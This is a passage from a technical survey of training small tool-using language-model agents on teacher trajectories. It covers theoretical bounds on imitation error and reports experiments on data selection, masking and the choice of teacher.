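The proof uses the probability that student and teacher disagree anywhere in a run. Their runs are identical up to the first disagreement, so this probability is the same whether it is measured on the teacher's runs or the student's. The proof therefore avoids the factor of $T$ that the classical proof introduces when it moves from the teacher's situations to the student's. A run with no disagreement gets the same reward as the teacher's, so the student's expected reward is lower than the teacher's by at most $R$ times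 the probability of a disagreement.

This doesn't contradict the 36% figure. A student that slips independently on 2% of steps will still stay on the teacher's path in only 36% of 50-step runs. But the error rate can fall as tasks get longer, because longer trajectories contain more examples to learn from. To have only a 5% chance of disagreeing with the teacher over 50 steps, the student needs an error rate of about 0.1% per step. Under the theorem's assumptions, training on enough trajectories will reach that 5% target, and the number needed doesn't grow with $T$.

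Those are strong assumptions. The student must use the same weights at every step, as language models do, or the number of possible policies grows with $T$ and the penalty can again be quadratic. The teacher must also be deterministic, but language models usually sample their output. If the teacher samples, halving the gap can take four times as many trajectories instead of twice as many. If rewards also accumulate at every step, the number of trajectories needed can again grow with the square of the length.

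Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the students' shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Their results for language generation were less clear. The formula is more useful for showing a trend than for calculating a number, because a direct count for a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights gives $\log|\Pi|$ of about 78 billion, while Toucan has 1.5 million trajectories.

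### Whether a small student can represent a large teacher

The most doubtful assumption for small students is *realizability*, which means that some setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher's behaviour exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as a case where it may fail. They prove that length then matters again, because even if the best available student is very close to the teacher, training on log loss can select one whose squared distance from the teacher is larger than the best student's by a factor that grows with the number of tokens. In the worst case, every method that adds up token-by-token losses has this problem, including methods that query the teacher. An estimator that avoids it exists, but computing it is impractical.

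A small student can have trouble even on a task with a single step. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, consider a teacher that usually gives a correct answer the student can't produce, and only occasionally gives one it can. For example, a teacher might normally solve a problem with one intricate program, but use three simple searches once in 100 attempts. A small student could learn the searches but rarely sees them. In the worst case, it needs on the order of 100 times as much data as it would if the teacher always used the searches. Even a perfect teacher can cause this coverage problem, and a collection with one trajectory per question is especially vulnerable to it.

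Zhang and colleagues also tested the two conditions on arithmetic and mathematics problems without tools. They made each teacher by applying reinforcement learning to the student's starting model, which guaranteed realizability. Students trained on these teachers' answers matched the teachers, and querying the teacher on the student's own attempts brought no further improvement. When a 3-billion-parameter student instead learned grade-school mathematics from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much stronger model, it fell well short of its teacher. This teacher differed in style as well as size, so the shortfall might reflect unfamiliar solutions as much as a lack of capacity.

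A result on agent tasks is more encouraging for small students. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 8-billion-parameter teachers for household, shopping and database tasks. The student recovered 99.3% of the teachers' advantage over its untrained version. But its average score on other kinds of task fell by 14.8 points, compared with 5.4 points when the teachers were the student's own size. The teachers and student came from the same model family, and a closed frontier model may be much harder to imitate.

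A student can also get results close to its teacher's while behaving differently. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, with 692 billion parameters, to an 8-billion-parameter student trained on its output. On competition mathematics, their distributions of answer length differed by 30% (total variation, where 100% means no overlap), but their scores differed by only 5.5 points. Performance bounds based on how closely a student resembles its teacher can therefore be far too pessimistic. A small student almost certainly can't represent everything a frontier teacher does, but how much this lowers its performance depends on which differences affect success.

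### Knowledge missing from the transcript

More capacity and more data don't help if the teacher acted on information that the recording omits. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The recordings contain only the choice and the result. A model trained on them learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When it acts alone, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with probability 1, although the true probability is one half. It makes this error because it treats its own random choice as evidence of where the prize is, as the expert's informed choice was.

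Tool-use trajectories can have the same gap. For example, a teacher might look up order A-4471 because its instructions listed the customer's orders, and a developer might then remove that list before training. The student sees a vague request followed by a specific order number, and it can learn to invent a plausible number when it should ask for one. The invented number stays in the context, and the student's next steps rely on it as if it were real. Since the informed teacher never opened the wrong order, no trajectory shows how to notice the mistake.

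Closed models routinely withhold their reasoning, but this causes less trouble when the reasoning only processes text the student can also see. A teacher may work out privately that tomorrow is 3 March, but the student has today's date and so has the information it needs to learn the same calculation, though it may be unable to do it without writing out the steps. Ortega and colleagues also note that the problem shrinks when observations reveal the hidden fact. In *MCP-Flow*, for example, the student could infer from the request which tool the developers had told GPT-4o to use.

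Another option is to give the teacher less information. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), people demonstrated maze games while seeing only their immediate surroundings, so they had to explore. The students saw the full screen, and those trained on these demonstrations did better on unfamiliar mazes than those trained on demonstrations by fully informed players. A robot task, fitting pegs into holes, gave the same result. One term in the paper's error bound grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is the information the demonstrator has about the particular task and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. Cutting $I$ to a quarter reduces this term as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks. The theorem assumes a deterministic, realizable teacher, and mazes are very different from software tools. But the principle plausibly applies to tool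 use too, because a teacher that has to look up an order number shows the student how to do it.

### Visible cues that mislead

A student can also go wrong when the transcript contains everything it needs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that learns to drive from images showing the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model can predict braking from the light and ignore pedestrians. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until it does. A model that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road and drives well. In *causal confusion*, as the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains, the learner sees all the expert's inputs but doesn't know which of them caused the expert's actions.

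To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs in several control tasks and Atari games. Students with this extra information needed many more demonstrations or failed. In Pong, they predicted held-out expert actions better than the other students but scored worse when they played. The team found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment. A model given the car's past positions predicted the expert better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for a model without them, though results varied widely.

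Tool-using students always see their own earlier calls, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) identifies the previous action as an especially common misleading cue. One would expect a student that relies on this cue to repeat itself, as the web-browsing student did when it kept making a useless click. Interface shortcuts fit the same pattern. The name `search_trains` appears with its description in every training trajectory, so imitation can't show the student which of the two should guide the call. The problem may be milder for language models because, unlike the small networks in these experiments, they start with extensive knowledge of what names and descriptions mean. It still occurs in imitation learning, though, and *GABRIL* (2025) addresses it by using records of where people look to steer a student towards the right cues.

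### How low the loss must be

Causal confusion might suggest that a low loss on teacher data means little. Xie and colleagues prove that it can guarantee a lot, provided it is low enough in total. Let $L$ be the student's expected loss over a whole teacher trajectory, minus the part that even a perfect copy of the teacher would incur because the teacher's output is partly random. Then

$$|\,\text{teacher's success rate} - \text{student's success rate}\,| \le \sqrt{L/2}$$

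The proof compares the probabilities that the two models give to complete trajectories. Tool responses follow the same rules for both models, so their probabilities cancel, leaving only the differences at the tokens the models write. A standard inequality turns the sum of those differences into a limit on how far the two models can differ in any success rate. The result assumes that both models sample at temperature 1 and use identical tools and stopping rules.

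The bound has no separate factor for length, but $L$ is a sum over tokens, so a useful guarantee on a long trajectory requires a very small loss per token. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points, $L$ must be no more than 0.02, which over 2,000 tokens is an average excess loss of 0.00001 per token. An average of 0.001 would look excellent on a training chart, but it adds up to 2, and at that value the bound no longer limits the gap.

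This also explains how the brake-light model can have a low average loss and still fail. Suppose a drive contains 1,000 decisions, and the model assigns a probability of 0.01 to the expert's first braking action. That decision adds 4.6 to the total loss but only 0.0046 to the average. In a tool-use trajectory, the decisive token might be the one that determines whether the model calls a tool or asks the user a question. Developers who rely on a closed teacher also can't compute $L$ exactly, because they don't know how much of the loss comes from the teacher's own randomness. The bound also assumes identical tools, so a low loss guarantees nothing once someone renames or changes them.

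### Whether a student can exceed its teacher

A perfect copy of a teacher has the same average score as the teacher, so people often claim that imitation can't produce a model better than its teacher. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) is more cautious, saying that imitation is not generally meant to outperform the expert, but that some methods add mechanisms that can.

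A success filter is one such mechanism. If a teacher solves each task in a set in 60% of its attempts, a perfect copy of all its attempts would also succeed 60% of the time, but a student that could reproduce only the successful ones would always succeed. Xie and colleagues point out that filtering changes the target of imitation to the teacher's behaviour given that it succeeded. In their experiments, filtering increased the share of the teachers' advantage that students recovered, by 6.5 percentage points in one group of tasks and 7.0 in another. In a separate test, a student trained on filtered answers scored slightly above its specialist teachers in mathematics (26.1 against 25.6) and coding (23.8 against 22.7) but below them in following instructions (46.4 against 49.0). The student's leads are small, and the team chose the training settings using the same benchmarks, so this is only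 weak evidence that it surpassed its teachers.

A filter helps when successful attempts differ from failed ones in something the student can see and copy, such as reading a tool's documentation before calling it. It doesn't help when success was luck. If the teacher in the two-box problem guesses, and a filter keeps only the runs that found the prize, the resulting data is identical to that of an expert who knew where the prize was. A student trained on this data will learn to predict success every time, even though it will still succeed only half the time.

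A student can also outperform its teacher by averaging out the teacher's errors, provided they are scattered. Suppose a teacher picks the right tool 70% of the time and each of two wrong tools 15% of the time. Log loss trains the student to match these proportions, so a student that always takes its most probable choice will pick the right tool every time. The teacher would get five such choices in a row right in only 17% of runs. But if the teacher picks the same wrong tool 60% of the time, this student will always be wrong. When averaging helps, the teacher could often make the same gain by taking its own most probable choice, so a student may beat the teacher's recorded performance without beating the teacher at its best.

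In both cases the student's advantage comes from an addition to copying, either the check that decides which trajectories to keep or the rule for choosing an action. Other sources of information can also give a student an advantage. The student that narrowly beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Windows tasks had learned from human routes as well as Claude's suggestions.

### Predictions that experiments can check

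The theory leads to several predictions about tool-using students:

- If a student can represent its teacher, longer tasks should not by themselves require more trajectories when the score is simply success or failure. For a small student with a very different teacher, the gap should tend to grow with length.
- Corrections in situations the student reached should help most when the student can't fully represent the teacher and mistakes are reversible. They should add little when teacher and student share a starting model.
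- Trajectories that show errors and repairs should help with those kinds of error, even if they add no new tasks. They should do less for failures the teacher never encountered.
- A student that relies on an interface shortcut should fail when someone renames a tool and leaves its description unchanged. Its average loss on ordinary teacher trajectories may give no warning.
- Teachers that have to look up what they need should produce students that cope better with new tasks than teachers that already know the answer. Students of informed teachers should invent missing details more often.
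- A success filter should raise scores where visible good practice leads to success. Where success depends on luck, it should make students more confident without making them more accurate.

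## Experiments that vary the data

A developer can try to improve a student by recording more trajectories, choosing different tasks, discarding some attempts or changing which tokens count toward the loss. To find out which changes help, researchers train copies of one student on different versions of the data from the same teacher. Differences between the copies then come from the data or from random variation between training runs.

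### More data or a better base model

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) predates most tool-use collections. The team trained student models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, without tools. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the students did no better than the base models they started from. Training on more conversations didn't raise these scores, while starting from a larger base model raised them considerably. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and raters without expertise could easily miss their factual errors.

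The same team also had ChatGPT write about 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of one test. A student trained on these improved greatly on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy. So imitation could work well where the data covered the task.

Later work on tool use confirms that coverage and the base model matter, but it reports much larger gains. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026) trained students on GPT-4.1's successful trajectories for mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions. The average score of a student with 4 billion weights rose from 55.3% to 74.2%, closing about three quarters of the gap to the teacher's 80.7%. On other datasets of similar problems, it closed about half the gap. Persuasive style can't explain these gains, because final answers were scored against known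 ones. The base model still made a big difference, since the same method brought a 1.7B student to 62.2% and a 0.6B student to 49.0%.

In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, the broadest public study of agent data, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories and raised its average score on seven benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. They did not use five of those benchmarks in developing the data. Gudibande and colleagues' pessimism about broad imitation therefore doesn't apply well to tool use, perhaps because recent base models already have much of the knowledge the tasks require and mainly need to learn how to work in a harness.

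More data usually helps, with diminishing returns. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, trained a 7B coding model on randomly chosen trajectories. Increasing the number from 500 to 1,000 cut the loss on unseen trajectories by 12.6%, and increasing it to 2,000 cut the loss by a further 6.5%. In *Meta-Task*, Pan, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 32B student to use the command line, and its success rate was still rising when they had used all 3,221 of their trajectories.

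*LIMI* (2025) argues the opposite, that a few well-chosen demonstrations are better than many ordinary ones. Its student trained on 78 examples and scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a 53.7% improvement over models trained on 10,000 samples. If that improvement is relative, those models scored about 48%. The 78 examples focus on collaborative software development and scientific research, so the two sets differ in content as well as size, and we can't tell from the comparison whether 78 examples would beat 10,000 of the same kind. The result does suggest that a small set can be enough when it closely fits the intended use.

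### Which tasks the trajectories cover

Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 comparisons, most of them with an 8B student and 10,000 trajectories from one teacher, GLM-4.7. They tried 95 sources of tasks, and the choice of source made the largest difference. They tested the students on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix reported bugs in real Python software, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, where it has to complete varied tasks at the command line.

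On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, students scored between 0% and 32.3%, depending on the source of their training tasks. Those trained on artificial faults planted in real software scored highest. Those trained on the operating-system tasks from *AgentTuning* scored lowest, below the untrained model's 5.3%. On Terminal-Bench, the best source was a forum where computer users ask for help, which gave 10.9%, but students trained on it solved only 13.3% of the SWE-bench tasks. A mixture of the top four sources averaged 18.2% over three benchmarks, against 16.7% for the best single source, mainly because it nearly doubled the Terminal-Bench score.

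At larger scale, a lack of variety within the sources limited the gains. The team first expanded the data by recording more attempts at the same tasks, and scores levelled off between about 32,000 and 100,000 trajectories. They then had a model rewrite the 997 questions in the smallest source into more than 21,000 versions. With this change, a 32B student's scores kept rising over the same range, by 7.7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench. The rewriting added no new underlying problems, so varying the wording and constraints may have been enough to raise the scores. However, the team also changed how often each task appeared, which could explain part of the gain.

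Training on 100,000 trajectories from eight sources gave slightly higher scores on all three benchmarks than training on the same number from four, though the team did not consider the improvement reliable. Using sixteen sources gave lower scores than using four on all three. Variety helps, but a larger pool also brings in weaker sources.

Developers who pool trajectories from different collections must also reconcile their tool formats. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web research, reports that mismatched tool formats substantially lowered the resulting agents' performance. The model's developers therefore converted 20,217 research trajectories to a single environment with one tool for searching and one for visiting pages. We might expect a student that had learned what each tool does to cope better with differences in format, so this finding fits the idea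 of an interface shortcut. It doesn't prove it, because conflicting formats could simply make training harder.

Different kinds of task can also call for conflicting habits. In *OpenVisTool*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9B model to answer questions about images with tools that crop, enlarge or otherwise process them. When they trained a student only on visual search, where the answer is often a tiny detail, its score for recreating web pages in code fell from 42.0 to 21.6. The team thinks it had learned to zoom in on small regions when it needed to consider the whole page. A student trained on all five kinds of task averaged 45.8, while those trained on one kind averaged between 37.0 and 41.7. The combined set was also larger, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

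### Successful attempts and useful steps

Most builders keep only successful trajectories, but several experiments suggest that this filter has less effect than one might expect. Han used a public collection of 67,074 trajectories in which an agent tries to fix software, 32,161 of them successful. A student trained on 500 successful trajectories had a loss of 0.479 on unseen ones, while a student trained on 500 chosen at random had a loss of 0.474, which is not significantly different.

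Han then ranked the successful trajectories by a quality score that penalises repeated errors and unnecessary steps. A student trained on the 2,000 best had a 3.6% lower loss than one trained on 2,000 random ones, but only on test trajectories that also scored highly. On randomly chosen test trajectories the two students had nearly the same loss (0.3943 and 0.3939), and on low-ranked ones the student trained on the top-ranked data did slightly worse. The selection seems to have taught that student to predict one style of trajectory. Han relied on loss because 7B models solve only about 1% of such tasks, too few for a useful comparison, so the experiment can't show whether either student would have solved more tasks.

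In Pan and colleagues' experiment, a teacher model attempted synthetic command-line tasks 14,040 times, and 5,004 attempts passed the tests. A language model then reviewed these successes and removed those in which the files gave away the solution or the interaction was too short to teach much. The 32B student solved 28.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks after training on all 5,004 trajectories and 31.8% after training on the 3,221 that remained after the review. This agrees with the theoretical prediction that filtering for success works poorly when attempts succeed for reasons other than good practice.

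A failed attempt can also contain much that is worth copying. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, devised a way to use it:

1. They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories from a public collection of software repairs.
2. Claude 4 Sonnet, acting as a critic, labelled every step as good, unnecessary or harmful, without being told whether the attempt had succeeded.
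3. In the failed trajectories, they masked the steps labelled harmful.
4. They left the masked steps in the student's input, so that it could still learn from what the teacher did next.

In the timetable example, this method would stop training the student to write "3 March" but would still train it to repair the date after the error. The team tested the method on SWE-bench Verified with a 32B student.

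| Training trajectories | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 |
| 5,000 failed | 28.5 |
| 5,000 failed, harmful steps masked | 29.7 |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9 |
| All 10,000 | 28.5 |
| All 10,000, harmful steps masked in the failed ones | 32.2 |
| All 10,000, harmful steps masked in both groups | 29.4 |

Training on failed trajectories alone (second row) produced about 90% of the improvement that training on successful ones did. Most of what the student learned must therefore be present in both, such as how to operate the harness, find the relevant files and run tests. The team checked 20 trajectories by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps in the failed ones were mistakes.

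Masking harmful steps added 3.7 points when the student trained on all 10,000 trajectories. With masking, this student beat one trained only on successful trajectories by 1.3 points, but it also had twice as much data. Two students trained on identical data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average, so the 1.3-point lead needs replication. The evidence for masking is stronger on the failed trajectories, where the team trained several students and still found an improvement of about one point.

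The critic was also unreliable. It caught only 28% of the steps people had labelled harmful, and about 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. These false positives may explain why also masking steps in the successful trajectories lowered the score to 29.4%. A better critic could make the method more valuable.

### Masking tool outputs

Developers routinely mask observations. In *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. Their teacher, a 9B model first trained by reinforcement learning to search legal contracts, was far from a frontier model. They trained a 0.5B student for CUAD, a set of questions about contracts, and a 1.5B student for a set of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The table gives the percentage of questions each student answered correctly at the first attempt.

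| Training text | Contracts (0.5B) | Court cases (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 28.3 |
| Answers only | 28.5 | 33.1 |
| Answers with reasoning | 36.5 | 44.2 |
| Trajectories, tool outputs counted | 41.0 | 49.5 |
| Trajectories, tool outputs masked | 45.8 | 55.4 |

Masking added 4.8 points on contracts and 5.9 on court cases. On contracts, the student trained without a mask included more of the correct material in its answers (58.2% against 52.6%), but much more of what it wrote was wrong or irrelevant. Learning to reproduce retrieved contract text may have encouraged it to write longer, less selective answers. The experiment supports the usual mask, but it used only one small student per benchmark, and the variation between training runs is unreported. A larger student might lose less from learning to predict tool outputs because it has more capacity.

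### Tool calls that contribute to the answer

A teacher model told to use tools may call one even when it could answer without it. The answer is correct, so the trajectory passes a success filter, and the student model learns to make the unnecessary call. Xiang and colleagues designed a filter to remove such trajectories.

They began with a 9B model, which they call a probe, and had it attempt each question four times without tools. They kept only questions that it answered correctly at most twice. A stronger teacher, Qwen3.5-Plus, then recorded a trajectory for each one. If its answer was correct, the probe tried the question four more times, now with the teacher's tool calls and observations in its input but without the teacher's reasoning or final answer. The trajectory stayed in the collection only if

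$$\bar{p}_{\text{tool}} - \bar{p}_0 \ge 0.25$$

where $\bar{p}_0$ is the probe's success rate without the recorded calls and $\bar{p}_{\text{tool}}$ is its success rate with them. In other words, the recording had to produce at least one more correct answer in four attempts.

With equal training budgets, a 9B student trained on trajectories with both correct answers and useful tool calls scored 1.7 points higher than one trained on trajectories selected only for correct answers. It scored 3.4 points higher than one trained on trajectories selected only for useful tool calls. Both criteria therefore seem to help, but selecting for useful tool calls adds only a little.

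One reason may be that four attempts give a noisy measurement. Suppose the recorded calls are useless and the probe has a 25% chance of answering correctly with or without them. A trajectory that reached this stage would still pass about 36% of the time by luck. The filter also measures whether the calls help the probe, not whether the teacher relied on them. That may help training, since the student in this comparison started from the same model as the probe.

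Xiang and colleagues also tested whether the students' tool calls were useful. They gave the original 9B model the calls and observations that each trained student had produced, again without the student's reasoning or answer. The original model scored 33.3 on its own, 42.1 with the calls of the student trained on data filtered only for correctness, and 44.5 with those of the student trained on fully filtered data. The student trained on fully filtered data scored 45.8 itself, so nearly all of its improvement came from gathering better evidence. This is good evidence that students learn more than the appearance of tool use. It also weakens the case against filtering only for correctness, since the student trained that way made useful calls too.

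### Short trajectories and repeated actions

Raoof and colleagues got better results by training on longer trajectories. Keeping only trajectories with at least five turns gave 29.0% on their SWE-bench tasks and 11.6% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 26.7% and 10.5% for removing attempts that had run out of time. Longer trajectories contain more text to learn from, but the advantage remained when the team equalised the number of training tokens. Very short trajectories may show too little of how to respond to observations.

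Cao and colleagues tested concision more directly. They had noticed that their students often got stuck, for example by repeating nearly the same search query. To measure this, they scored the similarity between the student's thought and action at each turn and those of the most similar earlier turn, on a scale from 0 to 1. Students repeated themselves much more than their teacher, with scores sometimes approaching 0.9, and the repetition was worse in smaller models and longer attempts.

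The team then asked the teacher to redo its longer trajectories more briefly, which cut them from an average of 5.0 steps to 2.7. Training on the shorter versions made almost no difference on HotpotQA. A 4B student went from 66.6% to 66.4% and a 3B student from 61.6% to 62.0%, so the length of the demonstrations was apparently not the cause.

Students also got stuck on the questions they had trained on, so unfamiliar questions can't fully explain the problem. Compounding errors still could, since they can begin as soon as a student's first search differs from the teacher's. A student that relies too heavily on its previous action would also get stuck, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't distinguish between the possible causes.

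Their remedy, Progress-Aware Distillation, adds the student's own attempts to the data as examples of what to avoid. For each question, the student makes one attempt $\tilde{\tau}$, which is paired with the teacher's trajectory $\tau$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{\log p_\theta(\tau)}{|\tau|} - \frac{\log p_\theta(\tilde{\tau})}{|\tilde{\tau}|}\right] - f\right) - \lambda \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

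where $|\tau|$ and $|\tilde{\tau}|$ are lengths in tokens, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are fixed weights. The last term is the ordinary imitation loss. The first term trains the student to find the teacher's trajectory more probable than its own, and a larger margin $f$ makes this correction stronger. The margin grows if the student repeated itself more than the teacher did, and also if it gave a wrong answer. With typical settings, a wrong attempt whose repetition score is 0.4 above the teacher's has a margin of 0.35, while a correct attempt with no extra repetition has a margin of 0.

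This raised the eight students' average accuracy by 4.7 points on the kinds of question used in training and by 4.9 points on the other datasets. The students also used about a fifth fewer tokens. On HotpotQA, their searches found new relevant passages more often, so the students weren't merely rewording the same unsuccessful query. The team chose the training settings using the same questions that produced the 4.7-point gain, but not those that produced the 4.9-point gain.

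Training the students again on their own correct attempts did not improve accuracy in any of four tests and increased repetition in all of them. The failed and repetitive attempts seem to have been the useful part of the new data. A version whose margin depended only on wrong answers, not repetition, still raised the 4B student from 74.2% to 76.4%, compared with 78.0% for the full method. Much of the benefit therefore came from contrasting the student's attempts with the teacher's.

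### Trajectories without the teacher's reasoning

Lyngkhoi and colleagues' table provides the clearest evidence of what a student loses when a closed teacher withholds its reasoning. Adding reasoning to the answers raised the score by 8.0 points on contracts and 11.1 on court cases. But neither student trained on trajectories. The loss could be smaller with trajectories, because the student can infer some of the missing reasoning from the calls and observations.

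Other results suggest that a student can learn a lot without a teacher's long private reasoning. Pan and colleagues switched off their teacher's thinking mode, and training on its trajectories still raised their 32B student's score on Terminal-Bench from 4.1% to 31.8%. A student that He and colleagues trained on reasoning Claude had reconstructed afterwards also did well on Windows tasks. Neither team trained a comparison student on full original reasoning, so either student might have done better with it.

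To measure the effect properly, an experiment would need to keep the calls and observations fixed and vary only the reasoning between them, from complete to summarised, reconstructed or absent. None of these teams did that. How much the student loses without the full reasoning probably depends on the step. An error message can be enough to explain a corrected date, but when a teacher weighs several possibilities and then switches approach, the student can learn much less from the next call alone.

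### Four meanings of quality

Researchers who recommend "high-quality" trajectories may mean ones that are correct, diverse, concise or easy for the student to learn from. The experiments give stronger evidence for some of these qualities than for others. The effects in the table come from different student models and tests, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

| Meaning of quality | Comparison | Effect (points) |
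|---|---|---|
| Correct result | Successful or failed attempts (Slinko and colleagues) | +2.4 |
| Correct steps | Harmful steps masked or counted (Slinko and colleagues) | +3.7 |
| Success without giveaways | Reviewed or unreviewed successes (Pan and colleagues) | +3.3 |
| Useful tool calls | Usefulness test added to success filter (Xiang and colleagues) | +1.7 |
| Diverse tasks | Four sources or one (Raoof and colleagues) | +1.5 |
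| Concise demonstrations | Shortened or original trajectories (Cao and colleagues) | −0.2 and +0.4 |

Correctness matters, but checking only a trajectory's final result misses many errors. Diversity matters more than the gain from mixing sources suggests, because a badly chosen source can lower a student model's score by 30 points on tasks the source doesn't cover. Of the three qualities, concision has the weakest evidence.

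Learnability is the hardest quality to judge from these experiments. Xiang and colleagues come closest to testing it, because their filter keeps trajectories that help a model of the student's size. But when every trajectory comes from one teacher, filtering can only choose among trajectories that share that teacher's tendencies.

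## Experiments that vary the teacher

A developer who records trajectories also has to choose which model to record. Several teams have trained copies of one student on different teachers' trajectories, and the model with the best test scores was often not the best teacher, even though it solves more tasks and makes fewer mistakes.

### Four teachers on the same tasks

The most detailed comparison is in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026). Yang, Tao and colleagues built a collection of command-line tasks for it, called Terminal-Lego. They took questions from StackOverflow, a programming Q&A site, and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each one into a task with instructions, input files, a reference solution and tests. They then ran every reference solution in a fresh container (an isolated Linux system) and kept the 15,389 of 36,846 candidate tasks whose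 tests passed.

All teachers and students used the same harness, Terminus-2, which gives a model a terminal as its only tool. At each turn, the model writes an analysis, a plan and commands.

Four teachers each contributed 8,100 successful trajectories on the same tasks, so every student trained on the same number of trajectories and equally hard problems. The team trained Qwen3 models of two sizes on each set and ran them three times on the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores are percentages of tasks solved.

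| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per trajectory | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Training greatly improved every student from its starting score of 2.5% (8B) or 3.4% (32B). But the strongest teacher produced the weakest students, and the weakest teacher produced the strongest. GLM-5 beat Qwen3.5-Plus both at solving tasks and at teaching the 32B student, so the ranking wasn't completely reversed.

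The best and worst 32B students differ by 5.1 points, or between four and five tasks. Raoof and colleagues tested 32B students on the same benchmark and report standard errors of 1.3 to 1.7 points for scores near 21%, not counting variation between training runs. Given those errors, the 5.1-point gap is probably real, especially as the 8B students show almost the same gap. The 1.1-point difference between DeepSeek and GLM-5 could easily be chance.

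Raoof and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained their 8B student on trajectories from five different teachers. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five models on their benchmarks but the worst teacher. Its student solved 3.8% of Terminal-Bench tasks and 21.7% of their SWE-bench tasks, compared with 8.6% and 28.0% for GLM-4.7's student. The best teacher also depended on the benchmark. Kimi K2.5's student solved 33.3% of the SWE-bench tasks, more than GLM-4.7's, but did slightly worse than GLM-4.7's on Terminal-Bench.

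In both studies the strongest teacher was a closed model with hidden reasoning, so its recordings may include less of the reasoning behind each command. Terminus-2 requires a written analysis and plan, which makes up for some of this, but neither comparison separates the effect of a teacher's strength from that of hidden reasoning.

### Length, errors and success

DeepSeek's trajectories were the longest, and longer attempts contain more mistakes and repairs, which might teach a student to recover from errors. To test this, Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek attempt 1,100 hard tasks five times each, then trained students on either the shortest or the longest successful attempt at each task. The longest attempts averaged 12.2 turns, 3.8 of them with errors, compared with 8.9 turns and 2.7 with errors for the shortest. The 32B student scored 12.7% when trained on the longest attempts and 13.9%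 when trained on the shortest, so the extra length didn't help.

This result doesn't show that very short trajectories are harmless, however, because even the shortest attempts here were more than twice as long as Opus's average of 3.8 turns. That average is below the five-turn minimum that improved students in Raoof and colleagues' experiments. DeepSeek's 8,100 trajectories also contained nearly twice as many turns to learn from as Opus's. Length can't explain the whole ranking, though, since GLM-5's trajectories were shorter than Qwen3.5-Plus's but produced a better 32B student.

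The team tested error recovery more directly by removing every trajectory in which the terminal had shown an error message. This left 1,700 tasks that all four teachers had completed without an error message. DeepSeek's 32B student still came first with 19.1%, followed by the students of GLM-5 (15.4%), Qwen3.5-Plus (11.2%) and Opus (10.5%). With about a fifth of the original data, DeepSeek's student lost 1.5 points, while the others lost between 4 and 6. DeepSeek's advantage therefore doesn't depend on visible errors and repairs. Such repairs may still be useful, since the overall score doesn't measure how well each student handles the errors its teacher would have met.

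Whether a trajectory succeeded mattered less than the common practice of filtering for success would suggest. A 32B student trained on 2,500 failed DeepSeek trajectories scored 16.1%, slightly above the student trained on 8,100 successful Opus trajectories. The 8B student gained much less from the failures and scored only 3.5%. As in Slinko and colleagues' experiment, a large enough student can apparently learn good working habits from failed attempts.

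### Looking before acting

Yang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's advantage to how often it checked its surroundings. It tended to list folders, read files and run partial commands before going on, while other teachers more often made a compact series of direct edits. To measure this, the team divided commands into actions, which change something, and inspections, which only look. (The paper calls inspections "observation commands", not to be confused with the observations they return.) The *Targeted Observation Ratio* (TOR) is the share of actions for which the teacher had already inspected the relevant file or folder:

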